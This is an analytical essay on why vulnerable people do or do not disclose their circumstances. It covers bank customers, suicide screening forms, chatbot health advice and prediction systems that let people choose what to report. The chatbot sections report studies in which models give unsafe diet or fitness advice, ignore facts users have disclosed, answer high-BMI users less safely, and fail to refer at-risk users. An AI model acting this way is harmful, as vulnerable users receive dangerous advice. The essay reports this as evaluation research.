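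Others had considered disclosing and decided against it. Isaac hasn't told his bank about his gambling addiction because he assumes it would stop him from gambling, which isn't how he wants to deal with the problem. Emily, who has an addiction and has been through a breakup, believes firms "only want your money". Abigail, who has paranoid schizophrenia, finds it too hard to tell anyone the full extent of her condition.

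More generally, people with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to reveal that they were struggling. If standard processes also serve them worst, British firms face the more harmful pattern from the worked example, in which people who don't disclose are at higher risk than those who do. Abigail, whose experience fits this pattern, found her bank's chatbot frustrating, and when she phoned, she had to speak to three people before reaching someone who took the time to help. She says being passed around like this stops her from telling people about her condition.

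### Do people who disclose do better?

The figures in the FCA's press release don't establish its claim that "those that do open up tend to have better experiences". Only people who had disclosed could say whether the firm then asked the right questions, so there is no matching figure for those who hadn't. The FCA also found that 44% of vulnerable customers and 33% of other customers reported negative experiences, but these figures don't separate vulnerable customers who disclosed from those who didn't.

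Even a direct comparison of customers who disclose with those who don't could mislead, because people choose whether and whom to tell. A customer is more likely to confide in a firm that already treats them well. Nathan, who has cystic fibrosis, told his bank that his finances were tight, and it invited him to a meeting, where he disclosed his condition. The bank was therefore helpful before he disclosed. But people may disclose mainly when they are in serious trouble, and then have worse experiences than customers who stay silent, even if disclosing helped them.

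In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vulnerable customers, 420 disclose their vulnerability. In one scenario, disclosure has no effect. Half of the customers use helpful firms, where 70% have a good outcome and 64% disclose. The other half use unhelpful firms, where 40% have a good outcome and 20% disclose. In another scenario, all firms are alike, and disclosure raises every customer's chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Half of the customers are in serious difficulty. Without disclosure, only 40% of them would have a good outcome, compared with 70% of the rest. Of those in serious difficulty, 64% disclose, compared with 20% of the rest.

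| | Disclosure has no effect; customers of helpful firms disclose more | Disclosure adds 20 points; people in serious difficulty disclose more |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes among people who disclosed | 63% | 67% |
| Good outcomes among people who stayed silent | 49% | 61% |
| Apparent benefit of disclosure | 14 points | 6 points |
| True benefit | 0 points | 20 points |

A survey would make disclosure look more than twice as beneficial in the scenario where it does nothing.

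A bank could measure the true effect of disclosure by inviting a random half of its customers to share their needs and comparing outcomes across both halves, including everyone who ignored the invitation. It wouldn't have to know who was vulnerable. Suppose half of its customers are, the invitation raises disclosure among them from 42% to 52%, and disclosing adds 20 percentage points to a person's chance of a good outcome. Good outcomes would rise by 2 points among vulnerable customers and by 1 point among all customers. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 39,000 customers in each half, which is feasible for a large bank. The result would apply to people who disclose because of an invitation, who are also the people a campaign for more disclosure would affect. But the bank would have to make sure that the invitation didn't help people in other ways, such as by mentioning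 a service they could use without disclosing anything.

### Firms that find no vulnerable customers

The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* describes a voluntary multiple-choice survey that 725 firms answered, followed by requests to 29 firms for evidence about how they monitor customers' outcomes. Firms with good practices were probably more likely to take part, and the survey answers were self-reported.

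The results in the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) show that those descriptions could be too generous. More than 85% of firms in retail markets said they had taken significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products, but only 29% said they tested how a product affects such customers and whether it meets their needs. Most of the 29 firms couldn't show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively.

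Most firms found it hard to identify vulnerability and encourage disclosure, a problem the FCA saw particularly in firms whose services are mainly digital. A branch employee may notice that a customer is confused or upset and ask about it, but a web form collects only the answers to its questions. A customer who gives up halfway through the form may leave no explanation.

A separate FCA survey of wealth management firms in 2023/24 found that, among firms with retail clients, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms had identified no vulnerable customers. Wealthy investors may be less vulnerable than most people, but they also fall ill and lose relatives. If one client in ten were vulnerable, a firm with 100 clients would have less than a one-in-30,000 chance of having no vulnerable clients. Nearly all of these firms must have vulnerable clients they have not identified.

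Better records would help people who have already disclosed. The FCA praised firms that record customers' needs in a central system, so that people don't have to repeat sensitive information. But when it examined how seven banks and building societies handle bereavement and powers of attorney, it found call handlers at some of them who didn't check what was on file.

The FCA also considers it good practice to use AI to spot possible signs of vulnerability. This proxy inference could reach people who say nothing, but it could also lead a bank to act on a gambling addiction that a customer like Isaac has deliberately kept from it. Nearly a quarter of the people who gave reasons for their discomfort didn't want to be treated differently, and an accurate guess would override that wish.

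### Encouraging disclosure or designing without it

The FCA wants firms to encourage disclosure because they can't adapt to needs they don't know about. It thinks firms can remove some of the barriers to disclosure by explaining what they can offer and reassuring people that they won't get a worse deal. Since July 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to deliver good outcomes for all retail customers, including vulnerable ones. Some of the support that interviewees valued most was personal. When Malik told his bank about his anxiety and a rent increase, the same employee began phoning him every three weeks, which no bank could do for every customer.

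Explaining the available help is inexpensive and worth doing, but the survey suggests it would have a limited effect. Of the uncomfortable customers, 19% didn't know their firm would help. They make up 5% of all vulnerable customers if a quarter of the sample was uncomfortable, or 8% if all 438 people who got the question were. If all of them had been silent and now disclosed, the disclosure rate would rise from 42% to 50% at most. An explanation might also persuade people like Louise, who see no connection between their health and their bank, but nobody has measured how many of them there are.

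The alternative is to build the help into the standard service. Only half of the people whom a firm had turned down for a product said they got an explanation. Malik's anxiety flared up after a lender refused him a loan without explanation, and when he contacted the lender, he learned that he qualified for a smaller one. Emily kept applying for credit cards to pay off her debts, and no lender explained its refusals or pointed her to debt advice. A firm could give every rejected applicant a reason, a source of help and a simple way to reach a person with the authority to reconsider, all of which Malik could have used without mentioning his anxiety.

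Refusals are also a fairly good way to find vulnerable people. In the survey, 25% of vulnerable customers said a firm had ever turned them down for a product they thought suitable, compared with 11% of other customers. If half of all adults are vulnerable, about 69% of adults who have had such a refusal are vulnerable. Human review of refusals would reach many hidden vulnerable customers, but it would not help people like Greg, a 76-year-old who struggles with the internet. He wanted to know how much his pension would rise, but got lost in phone menus and gave up after about ten minutes.

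Offering everyone a phone line isn't enough either. In the FCA's 2024 survey of UK adults, at least 51% of people with all four kinds of vulnerability found customer service calls confusing and difficult because of their health, against 3% of people with none. Some customers with social anxiety prefer to deal with a firm online, and a customer can choose webchat over a phone call without explaining why. *Key takeaways from the FCA's vulnerability review* (Lees, 2025), written for the charity Money and Mental Health, lists the choice of channels as a main area for improvement, alongside how firms encourage and respond to disclosure.

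Customers will still have to disclose some needs. Bridget's bank has to know, and remember, that she can't read out a reference number. But firms can learn about many problems without waiting for their own customers to disclose them. Some product teams already work with disability charities, and a firm that tested its phone menu with people recruited through those charities could discover why callers like Greg hang up.

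## Health risks that people do not mention to questionnaires and chatbots

Banks and welfare agencies mostly ask about circumstances that last for months or years. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day, and a patient may get only one question about them, on a waiting-room form. Many US clinics use the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form whose last question asks how often, over the past two weeks, the patient has thought about self-harm or about being better off dead. Clinics that follow up the answers use this question as a routing rule. A clinician assesses the risk to patients who report such thoughts, but usually not to those who tick "not at all".

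Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not ask users a fixed question about health risks. Their safeguards depend largely on what users type, and a user at risk may write about something else, such as a diet.

### How many deaths follow a "no"

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies from 70 papers. The studies covered about 4.7 million people assessed for suicidal thoughts, 5,811 of whom later died by suicide. On the pooled estimate, 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment, so about 60% had not. Outside psychiatric care, only 22% had expressed them. Across individual studies, the share ranged from 0% to 97%. In the studies that followed groups over time, only 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years.

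The 60% figure is often stated more strongly than in the paper. A press article from Cambridge University Press, *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide*, describes these people as having denied suicidal thoughts when a doctor asked, in the weeks and months before they died. The paper says only that they had not expressed such thoughts at some earlier time. In 52 of the 71 studies, clinicians judged whether patients had suicidal thoughts without using a structured questionnaire, so some may have recorded "no suicidal thoughts" without asking directly. Because follow-up was long, years may also have passed between the assessment and the death.

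The clinical psychologist Joseph Obegi reviewed 22 studies published between 2000 and 2021 and found that roughly half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). About half of the people who died by suicide, and 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the week or month before.

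The first of those figures may be too low. Researchers can count someone as denying suicidal thoughts only if the person has revealed them in some other way, for example on paper or in an app, so the count misses people who hide them from everyone.

Reporting suicidal thoughts still indicates a higher risk of suicide. If 50 of 100,000 people outside psychiatric care will later die by suicide, McHugh and colleagues' pooled rates for such settings imply that 22% of those 50 would express suicidal thoughts if assessed, as would 4% of everyone else. About 4,000 people would then report suicidal thoughts, including 11 of the 50. Their death rate would be nearly seven times that of the 96,000 who report none, but 39 of the 50 deaths would be among those 96,000.

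Following up every "yes" takes about 360 assessments for each person who would otherwise die, compared with about 2,500 for every "no". A clinic that looks only at the average risk in each group will not follow up the people who answered "no", just as the best rule in the worked population left silent cases with the model.

### When "no" was the truth

*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* is an interview study at Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and care provider. Researchers searched Kaiser's Washington State records for patients who had answered "not at all" to the last question on the PHQ-9 and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 adults, and 26 agreed to be interviewed, most within two months of the attempt.

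Many of the 26 weren't having suicidal thoughts when they filled in the form, so they had concealed nothing. One said the answer was probably true at the time but hadn't taken long to change. Ten had been drinking when they attempted suicide, and several described an unplanned attempt after drinking heavily. Some people had recently had suicidal thoughts but answered based on how they felt in the doctor's office, although the form asks about the past two weeks.

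Others didn't think the question described them. One man said he never spends days feeling suicidal, because when the feeling comes he acts on it at once. He would have said yes if someone had asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed or out of control.

The rest had suicidal thoughts but didn't disclose them because they were embarrassed, didn't want the thoughts on their record, or feared that the clinic would call their family or send them to hospital. One woman expected her clinicians to blame everything on her drinking and do nothing. Another said "no" partly out of guilt, because she wanted her clinicians to feel they were helping her.

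These reasons limit what better disclosure could achieve. If half of the people who died without expressing suicidal thoughts had been concealing them, perfect honesty would raise the share of deaths that follow a "yes" from 41% to about 70%. If only a tenth had been, the share would rise to 47%. Nobody knows the true fraction, and 26 interviews can't establish it, particularly as ten of the people the researchers approached refused to talk and those who died couldn't be asked.

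People who had been afraid to answer wanted clinicians to listen without judging them or overreacting, which should make honesty easier. Honesty at an appointment can't reveal a crisis that begins three weeks later, so a clinic could also ask more often, or ask about heavy drinking, which the interview study suggests might identify some people at risk of an unplanned attempt. Matthew Large, one of McHugh's co-authors, argues in the press article that health services should stop rationing psychiatric care by whether patients report suicidal thoughts, and should offer good care to everyone with a mental illness. That would bring human attention to people who say "no" for any of these reasons, but it would require many more clinicians.

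### Estimating risk from health records

Clinics can search health records for people at risk without asking them anything. A statistical model can combine diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and earlier suicide attempts into a score, and the clinic can then contact the patients with the highest scores. One person interviewed at Kaiser Permanente, who had attempted suicide several times within a year and a half, wanted similar outreach. They thought a psychiatric nurse should call immediately when a patient with such a history starts sending strange emails.

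A model can also cover people who haven't visited a clinic lately. According to research cited in the interview study, nearly half of people who die by suicide have a health care visit in the month before their death, and most have one in the year before. A waiting-room form can't reach people who have no visit in that last month, but a model can use records from their earlier visits.

The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. McHugh and colleagues compared their results with earlier meta-analyses of risk questionnaires and of models that combine many risk factors. In psychiatric settings, the questionnaires and models did about as well as noting whether the patient had expressed suicidal thoughts. The comparison dates from 2019 and covers models with and without electronic records, so it doesn't show how well current models perform. It does show that adding risk factors hadn't automatically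 improved predictions.

Because suicide is rare, even a much better model would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one flags half of the people who will die by suicide and only 1% of everyone else. Among the same 100,000 people, it would flag about 1,025, of whom 25 would die by suicide, so about 98% of its flags would be false alarms. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, but an involuntary hospital admission would repeat the overreaction that made some people answer "no."

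A clinic could use the form and the model together. In psychiatric settings, 46% of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts. If a model also caught 46%, and the two methods missed people independently, together they would catch about 71%. But if each had the pooled false alarm rate of 19%, they would also flag about a third of the patients who would not die by suicide.

The two methods probably don't miss people independently, because much of a health record consists of past disclosures. A diagnosis of depression is on file only if the patient once described the symptoms to somebody. Someone who has never sought help can have an almost empty record and a low score, so a model of this kind is best at finding people who spoke up before and have since gone quiet. (It is a form of proxy inference, and raises the same worries about acting on what people chose not to say.)

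### Missing facts and ignored facts

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), based on figures OpenAI released in 2025. Many more ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, exercise and money, topics on which the same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another.

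A chatbot can give a vulnerable user bad advice because it lacks a relevant fact, as when someone with an eating disorder asks for a meal plan without mentioning the disorder. It can also give bad advice because it ignores a fact it has been given. Persuading people to disclose more helps only with the first failure. Three recent studies each include some mixture of the two.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health and personal finance questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell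 from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile was included.

In that first test the chatbots saw only the plain question. The second test added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. To choose realistic facts, the researchers asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which ones they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice. For health, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average, so people said they would disclose roughly the right things. But even five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients only from 3 to almost 4, and left a gap of about one point between ratings made with and without the full profile.

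Either failure could explain that last point, because the judge had 14 facts and the chatbot had at most five. The exact scores may also be unreliable, because no human expert checked the judge's ratings and what people say they would tell a chatbot may not match what they type.

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum to Gemma, GLM and Qwen, three models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question once with no information about the user and 16 times with a short invented biography of the user. The biographies varied in race, gender and body mass index (BMI), and 70% of them explicitly mentioned an eating disorder. A judge model, given the same information as the model that answered, rated each answer for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms.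 The ratings gave a safety score out of 100.

Adding a biography raised the average score by 6 to 8 points. Explicitly mentioning an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14 points. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography as with one.

Many of the questions used the forum's own slang or expressed a fear of gaining weight, and a clinician would probably have recognised the danger in them. The models often failed to act on these clues. They refused to answer only 0.04% of the time, so they usually failed by giving ordinary diet advice to someone it could harm. Even with a biography, Qwen scored lower than either of the other models did without one.

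For two of the models, answers to users with a high BMI also scored about 15 points lower on safety than answers to otherwise identical users with a low BMI. For Qwen, the gap was 25 points. That is more than the gain from mentioning the disorder. Wang, Chu and colleagues think the models rely on a stereotype of people with eating disorders as thin, white and female. If so, someone who doesn't fit the stereotype can disclose the disorder and still get a less safe answer than someone who does. The answers may be less safe than these scores suggest, because a clinician who checked a sample of the ratings saw more risk than the judge in 18% of cases and less in 7%.

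For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model rated 21% to 26% of these as high-risk, depending on the country, when it was given only the conversation.

For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness. The researchers compiled these facts into a profile and had the judge rate the same answers again. The high-risk share rose in every country, from 26–38% without the profile to 43–52% with it, or 1.35 to 1.64 times the original rate. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for that user. Fitness advice changed most, from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest, because exercise or fasting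 that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

ChatGPT's answers were the same in both ratings, but the judge had more information about the user in the second. The study therefore shows how much danger an evaluator overlooks by treating every user as average. It doesn't show that giving a chatbot more history makes its advice worse. In most of the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read, the fact needed to avoid the harm was already in the user's history, sometimes in the same conversation. They found that ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content but gave no extra warning or referral.

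| Test | What the chatbot had | What the judge had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempermann and colleagues, plain questions | The question | The question, then also a 14-fact profile | Highly vulnerable users' score fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 with the profile |
| Kempermann and colleagues, added facts | The question and up to five facts | The full profile | Score rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7 |
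| Wang, Chu and colleagues | A forum question, with or without a biography | The same message | Score rose by 6–8 points out of 100 with a biography |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | A real conversation, and possibly earlier ones | The conversation, then also facts from earlier ones | High-risk share rose to 1.35–1.64 times its original level |

Facts from earlier conversations fall between the two failures. The user has disclosed them, but the chatbot doesn't have them if it can't read old conversations, much as Bridget's bank kept forgetting that she was blind. Memory features can fix this, but they store more health information, which users may not want. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

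Developers have to decide whether to work on getting more people to disclose or on making answers safer for those who don't. Suppose 40% of vulnerable users mention their condition, and a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 25% of them and to 40% of those who say nothing. Overall, 34% of vulnerable users get an unsafe answer. If everyone disclosed, the figure would fall to 25%. The developer could get the same result without any extra disclosure by making the chatbot's answers as safe for people who say nothing as they are for people who disclose. For eating disorders this seems feasible, because the questions contained so many clues. It would be much harder for someone with an ulcer who asks about fasting without hinting at the ulcer, unless the chatbot asks about health conditions.

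### Do people tell machines more?

Some evidence suggests that people tell machines what they hide from people. In one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but Obegi puts much of the blame on how clinicians ask. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. She had kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend.

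People in general are less willing to confide in chatbots. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Each imagined using a chatbot to deal with two conditions, one more sensitive to discuss than the other. They rated their likelihood of sharing personal information, such as their medical data, at an average of 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, somewhat below the midpoint. The sensitivity of the condition made no significant difference, although willingness should have been higher for the more sensitive conditions if chatbots were especially good at drawing out embarrassing facts.

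Both findings can be true. The Dutch sample included many people who had never used a chatbot, who were less willing to share than those who had. People who confide in a chatbot at night have already chosen to talk to it, and may say far more than they would predict in a survey. Developers therefore see a lot of disclosure from some people at risk and none from others, and they can't tell from their logs how many at-risk people disclose nothing.

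More disclosure is also not always good for the person disclosing. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic on which honesty could be awkward. One group could edit their answers afterwards with an AI tool that highlighted identifying details, such as names, employers and dates, and suggested vaguer wording. They removed 41.2% of those details. A group that could edit freely but got no suggestions ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than before, yet felt equally in control of their privacy.

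Many people in the experiment had apparently shared details that they were happy to remove once someone pointed them out. Removing the details didn't significantly change the quality of the answers, so they hadn't been adding much. A health chatbot could in principle remove such details too, keeping "I had stomach surgery last month" but dropping the name of the hospital. But the experiment didn't test health conditions, and vaguer wording won't always be enough, because nobody can phone an anonymous person, even if a chatbot can give them safer advice.

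Sending chatbot users to a human may also discourage them from disclosing risk. Research cited by Li and colleagues attributes people's openness with computers to a sense that the computer won't judge them and will keep what they say private. Some of the Kaiser Permanente patients stayed silent because they feared what humans would do with their answers. If chatbot users learn that staff may read their conversations about suicide, some will probably stop having them. A developer that adds human review could then see fewer at-risk users in its data and wrongly conclude that fewer are at risk. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for chatbots, and it should depend on what the reviewers do and whether users agreed to the review beforehand.

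### How chatbots pass users to people

Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on referral. Its undated protocol on suicide and self-harm describes automated systems in its consumer app that look for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction and in questions about how to help somebody else. When they find any, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's location, taken from a directory run by the company ThroughLine. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, that it won't appear again for about two hours, and that users can dismiss it without affecting their account.

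Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines, so no human receives the case, and a user who calls a helpline has to repeat to a stranger what they just typed. This protects privacy and leaves the decision with the user, but the banner works only for people who are willing to disclose a second time, to a person.

Referral also depends on the chatbot's own judgement, which is unreliable. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude gives crisis resources when users signal self-harm but often misjudges when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. The non-profit advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support (Anthropic requires users to be adults). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella closely examined 128 high-risk ChatGPT conversations and found that in 56 of them the chatbot had failed to refer the user to a professional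 or had played down the urgency of the problem.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they judge that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes none of the chat. OpenAI already had a similar alert for parents who link their account to a teenager's.

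This is deferral in a narrow sense, because a person decides whether to send the message. The user never speaks to the reviewers, and the help comes from a friend or relative who may have no training. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system. The feature is also unavailable in shared workspaces for businesses and universities.

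The feature's reach is again the product of several rates. If 10% of users at risk enrolled, 80% of contacts accepted, the monitoring caught 70% of serious cases and the reviewers confirmed 90% of those, the feature would send a message for about 5% of users in serious danger. These figures are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. A spokesperson told NPR in September 2026 only that adoption had been "good".

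NPR's reporter found the feature easy to miss. Neither she nor her editor had received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the colleague asked about it, the chatbot's voice mode first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. The feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI said that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who are typing and seem to be in distress. Searching through a settings menu is harder for people in that state.

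Psychologists NPR interviewed disagreed about who would benefit. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, had heard members of peer support groups ask for a contact they could name in advance, while thinking clearly. Those people already talk to others about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who have never told anyone would sign up, because many of them believe they are a burden to others. The woman who confided only in ChatGPT might well not have signed up, had the feature existed then.

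Much of that reluctance comes from offering the feature to people who already feel at risk, since accepting it then means admitting the risk. A doctor's office asks every new patient for an emergency contact, so the answer reveals nothing about the patient's health. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the contact to all users before any emergency. If that raised enrolment in the invented example from 10% to 50%, messages would go out for about 25% of users in serious danger instead of 5%, though the monitoring would still depend on what users typed.

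## Classifiers that let people choose what to report

Clinics, banks and employers rarely tell people how much they would gain by disclosing something. *Participatory Systems for Personalized Prediction* (James, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents medical prediction models that give patients this information. Before a patient reports a group attribute, such as age, sex or HIV status, the system shows how much more accurate the prediction should become. A patient who declines gets a prediction from a generic model trained without those attributes.

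Most clinical models don't let patients choose what to report. The Denver HIV Risk Score, for example, requires patients to report their age, gender, ethnicity and sexual practices. Requiring personal details can even make a patient's prediction worse.

### How compulsory reporting can do harm

James and colleagues give an example with 101 imaginary people. The task is to detect an illness that every young woman and every older man has, and that nobody else has.

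| Group | People | Ill | Errors, generic model | Errors, compulsory reporting | Errors, people choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Young men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 | 0 |

The generic model can't distinguish the groups. It classifies everyone as healthy because healthy people outnumber ill people by one. The personalised model makes fewer errors overall but misclassifies every older woman. No model that just adds up points for age and sex can classify all four groups correctly. If being female earns enough points to flag a young woman, and being older earns enough to flag an older man, an older woman gets both sets of points and the model flags her too. Misclassifying older women produces the fewest errors because they are the smallest group. When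 people can choose, older women decline to report and the generic model classifies them correctly.

James and colleagues want their systems to give two guarantees. Write *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*h*) for the error rate of model *h* in group *g*, and *h*<sub>0</sub> for the generic model. The gain from reporting is

Δ<sub>*g*</sub> = *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>) − *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*h*)

Reporting must improve expected accuracy, so Δ<sub>*g*</sub> must be positive for every group that the system asks to report. People who stay silent must be no worse off than under the generic model, so their error rate can't exceed *R*<sub>*g*</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>).

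All this assumes that people want an accurate prediction. Patients who may have a serious illness usually do, but someone hoping for an organ transplant may prefer to look sicker than they are.

### From one extra model to a series of questions

The simplest version, called a minimal system, adds a generic model to an existing personalised one and lets people report either everything or nothing. A flat system lets them report any combination of attributes, such as HIV status without age, and can use a different model for each combination. A sequential system asks for one attribute at a time and shows the gain at each step.

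Asking one question at a time gives people better information. In a flat system trained on intensive care records, HIV-positive patients over 30 would see a gain of 3.7 percentage points for reporting HIV status alone and 16.7 points for reporting their age as well. The 13-point difference understates what they gain by reporting age, because the 3.7 is an average over all HIV-positive patients. The sequential system shows that, once patients have reported HIV status, those over 30 gain 21.5 points by reporting age and those under 30 gain nothing.

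To train a system, developers start with a pool of candidate models that includes the generic one. For a sequential system, the training procedure also lists every workable order of questions. It then gives each group the model that makes the fewest errors on that group's training records while using only attributes the group has reported. Finally, it uses separate records to check whether each question improves accuracy, and removes any whose apparent benefit could easily be chance.

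That check needs enough people in each group. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) calculated how often such a test must go wrong, given the group sizes, the number of attributes and the size of the gain. They found that in some real datasets no test could reliably show whether every group benefits. Human review of an affected group should be easier to test because the gain is so large. About 50 disclosed cases would usually confirm a drop in errors from 30% to 8%.

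### Results on patient records

James and colleagues tested their systems on six sets of medical records, each covering between 1,152 and 120,641 patients. The table gives the error rates of logistic regression models on patients who were not in their training data. A group counts as harmed if a statistical test found that the generic model would have served it better.

| Prediction | Generic model | Compulsory reporting | Minimal system | Sequential system | Groups harmed by compulsory reporting |
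|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 1 of 6 |
| Death after heart failure with shock (eICU database) | 22.6% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 16.1% | 2 of 4 |
| Death after heart failure with shock (MIMIC database) | 19.2% | 19.5% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 2 of 4 |
| Death within five years, colon cancer | 37.1% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 1 of 6 |
| Death within five years, lung cancer | 19.5% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 4 of 6 |
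| Death in intensive care | 21.7% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 0 of 4 |

Compulsory reporting harmed 10 of the 30 groups, while the sequential system harmed one. James and colleagues also tried letting everyone decline and filling in the missing attributes from similar patients, a form of proxy inference. This harmed at least one group in five of the six datasets.

The freedom to decline accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Among the eICU patients, it cut the error rate from 22.4% to 21.7%, and using several models cut it further to 16.1%. Developers can fit those models only if they have enough records from people whose group they know, and the procedure requires at least 30 per group. Hospitals know their patients' age and sex, but an operator that relies on disclosure would have to fit the models to records from people who had already disclosed.

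James and colleagues assumed that patients would report whenever it helped them; no patient in these experiments made a choice. The assumption is reasonable for age and sex in a hospital that must keep records confidential, but it is less obviously true of HIV status.

### Replacing the personalised model with a human reviewer

To see what happens when reporting has a cost, James and colleagues use a simple model of disclosure. Person *i* chooses the report *r* that gives the highest value of

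*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*) = *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*) − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*)

where *b* is the benefit and *c* the cost. The benefit grows as the error rate falls, and the cost never falls as a person reveals more. If the only choice is whether to disclose, people do so when the benefit exceeds the cost.

In a simulation on the intensive care records, James and colleagues drew each patient's burden of reporting at random between zero and a ceiling, which they raised in steps to 0.2. Patients reported if the benefit exceeded the burden. If a patient's benefit equals the gain in accuracy, the share who report is the gain divided by the ceiling. With the ceiling at 0.2 (20 points), about 86% of the group with the largest gain (17.2 points) would report, but only about 22% of the group with the smallest (4.3 points). The minimal and sequential systems beat the generic model at every level of participation.

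The simulation drew costs independently of a patient's risk, but the two may well be related for people deciding whether to disclose a disability or a mental illness.

Suppose the personalised model is a human reviewer. In the example population, disclosing cuts a group member's chance of a wrong decision from 30% to 8% on average. The benefit is 12 points in the lower-risk half, where the model is wrong 20% of the time, and 32 points in the higher-risk half, where it is wrong 40%. A cost of 0.1 means someone would give up 10 points of accuracy to avoid disclosing.

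If costs in both halves ranged evenly from 0 to 0.2, 60% of the lower-risk half and everyone in the higher-risk half would disclose. In the most harmful pattern in the worked population, only 20% of the higher-risk half disclose, which would require their costs to range evenly from 0 to 1.6. Their average cost would then be eight times as high as in the lower-risk half, while their benefit is less than three times as high. More than a third of them would stay silent even if disclosure turned a certain error into a certain correct decision. Costs this high may be realistic for some people. Some of the patients who hid suicidal thoughts feared being sent to hospital, and a more accurate assessment may have been what they wanted to avoid.

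Telling people the expected gain could make this pattern worse. *When Personalization Harms* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) cautions that such gains are group averages and aren't guaranteed for any individual. An operator that can't tell the two halves apart would have to show everyone the same 22-point gain. If people believed it, everyone in the lower-risk half would disclose, but disclosure in the higher-risk half would fall from 20% to about 14%. Review coverage would rise from 40% to 57%, but about 30 fewer people in the higher-risk half would get a review.

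An operator can probably do more by making disclosure less burdensome. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites research that found Android users withdrew consent much more often when apps asked for detailed data than when they asked for broad permissions. That is another reason for Sasha's employer not to ask which condition an applicant has.

### What the guarantee to silent people is worth

The promise that people who don't report will do no worse than with the generic model has some value if that model works reasonably well for them. But in a deferral system, the generic model is the automated system, which by definition fails hidden members.

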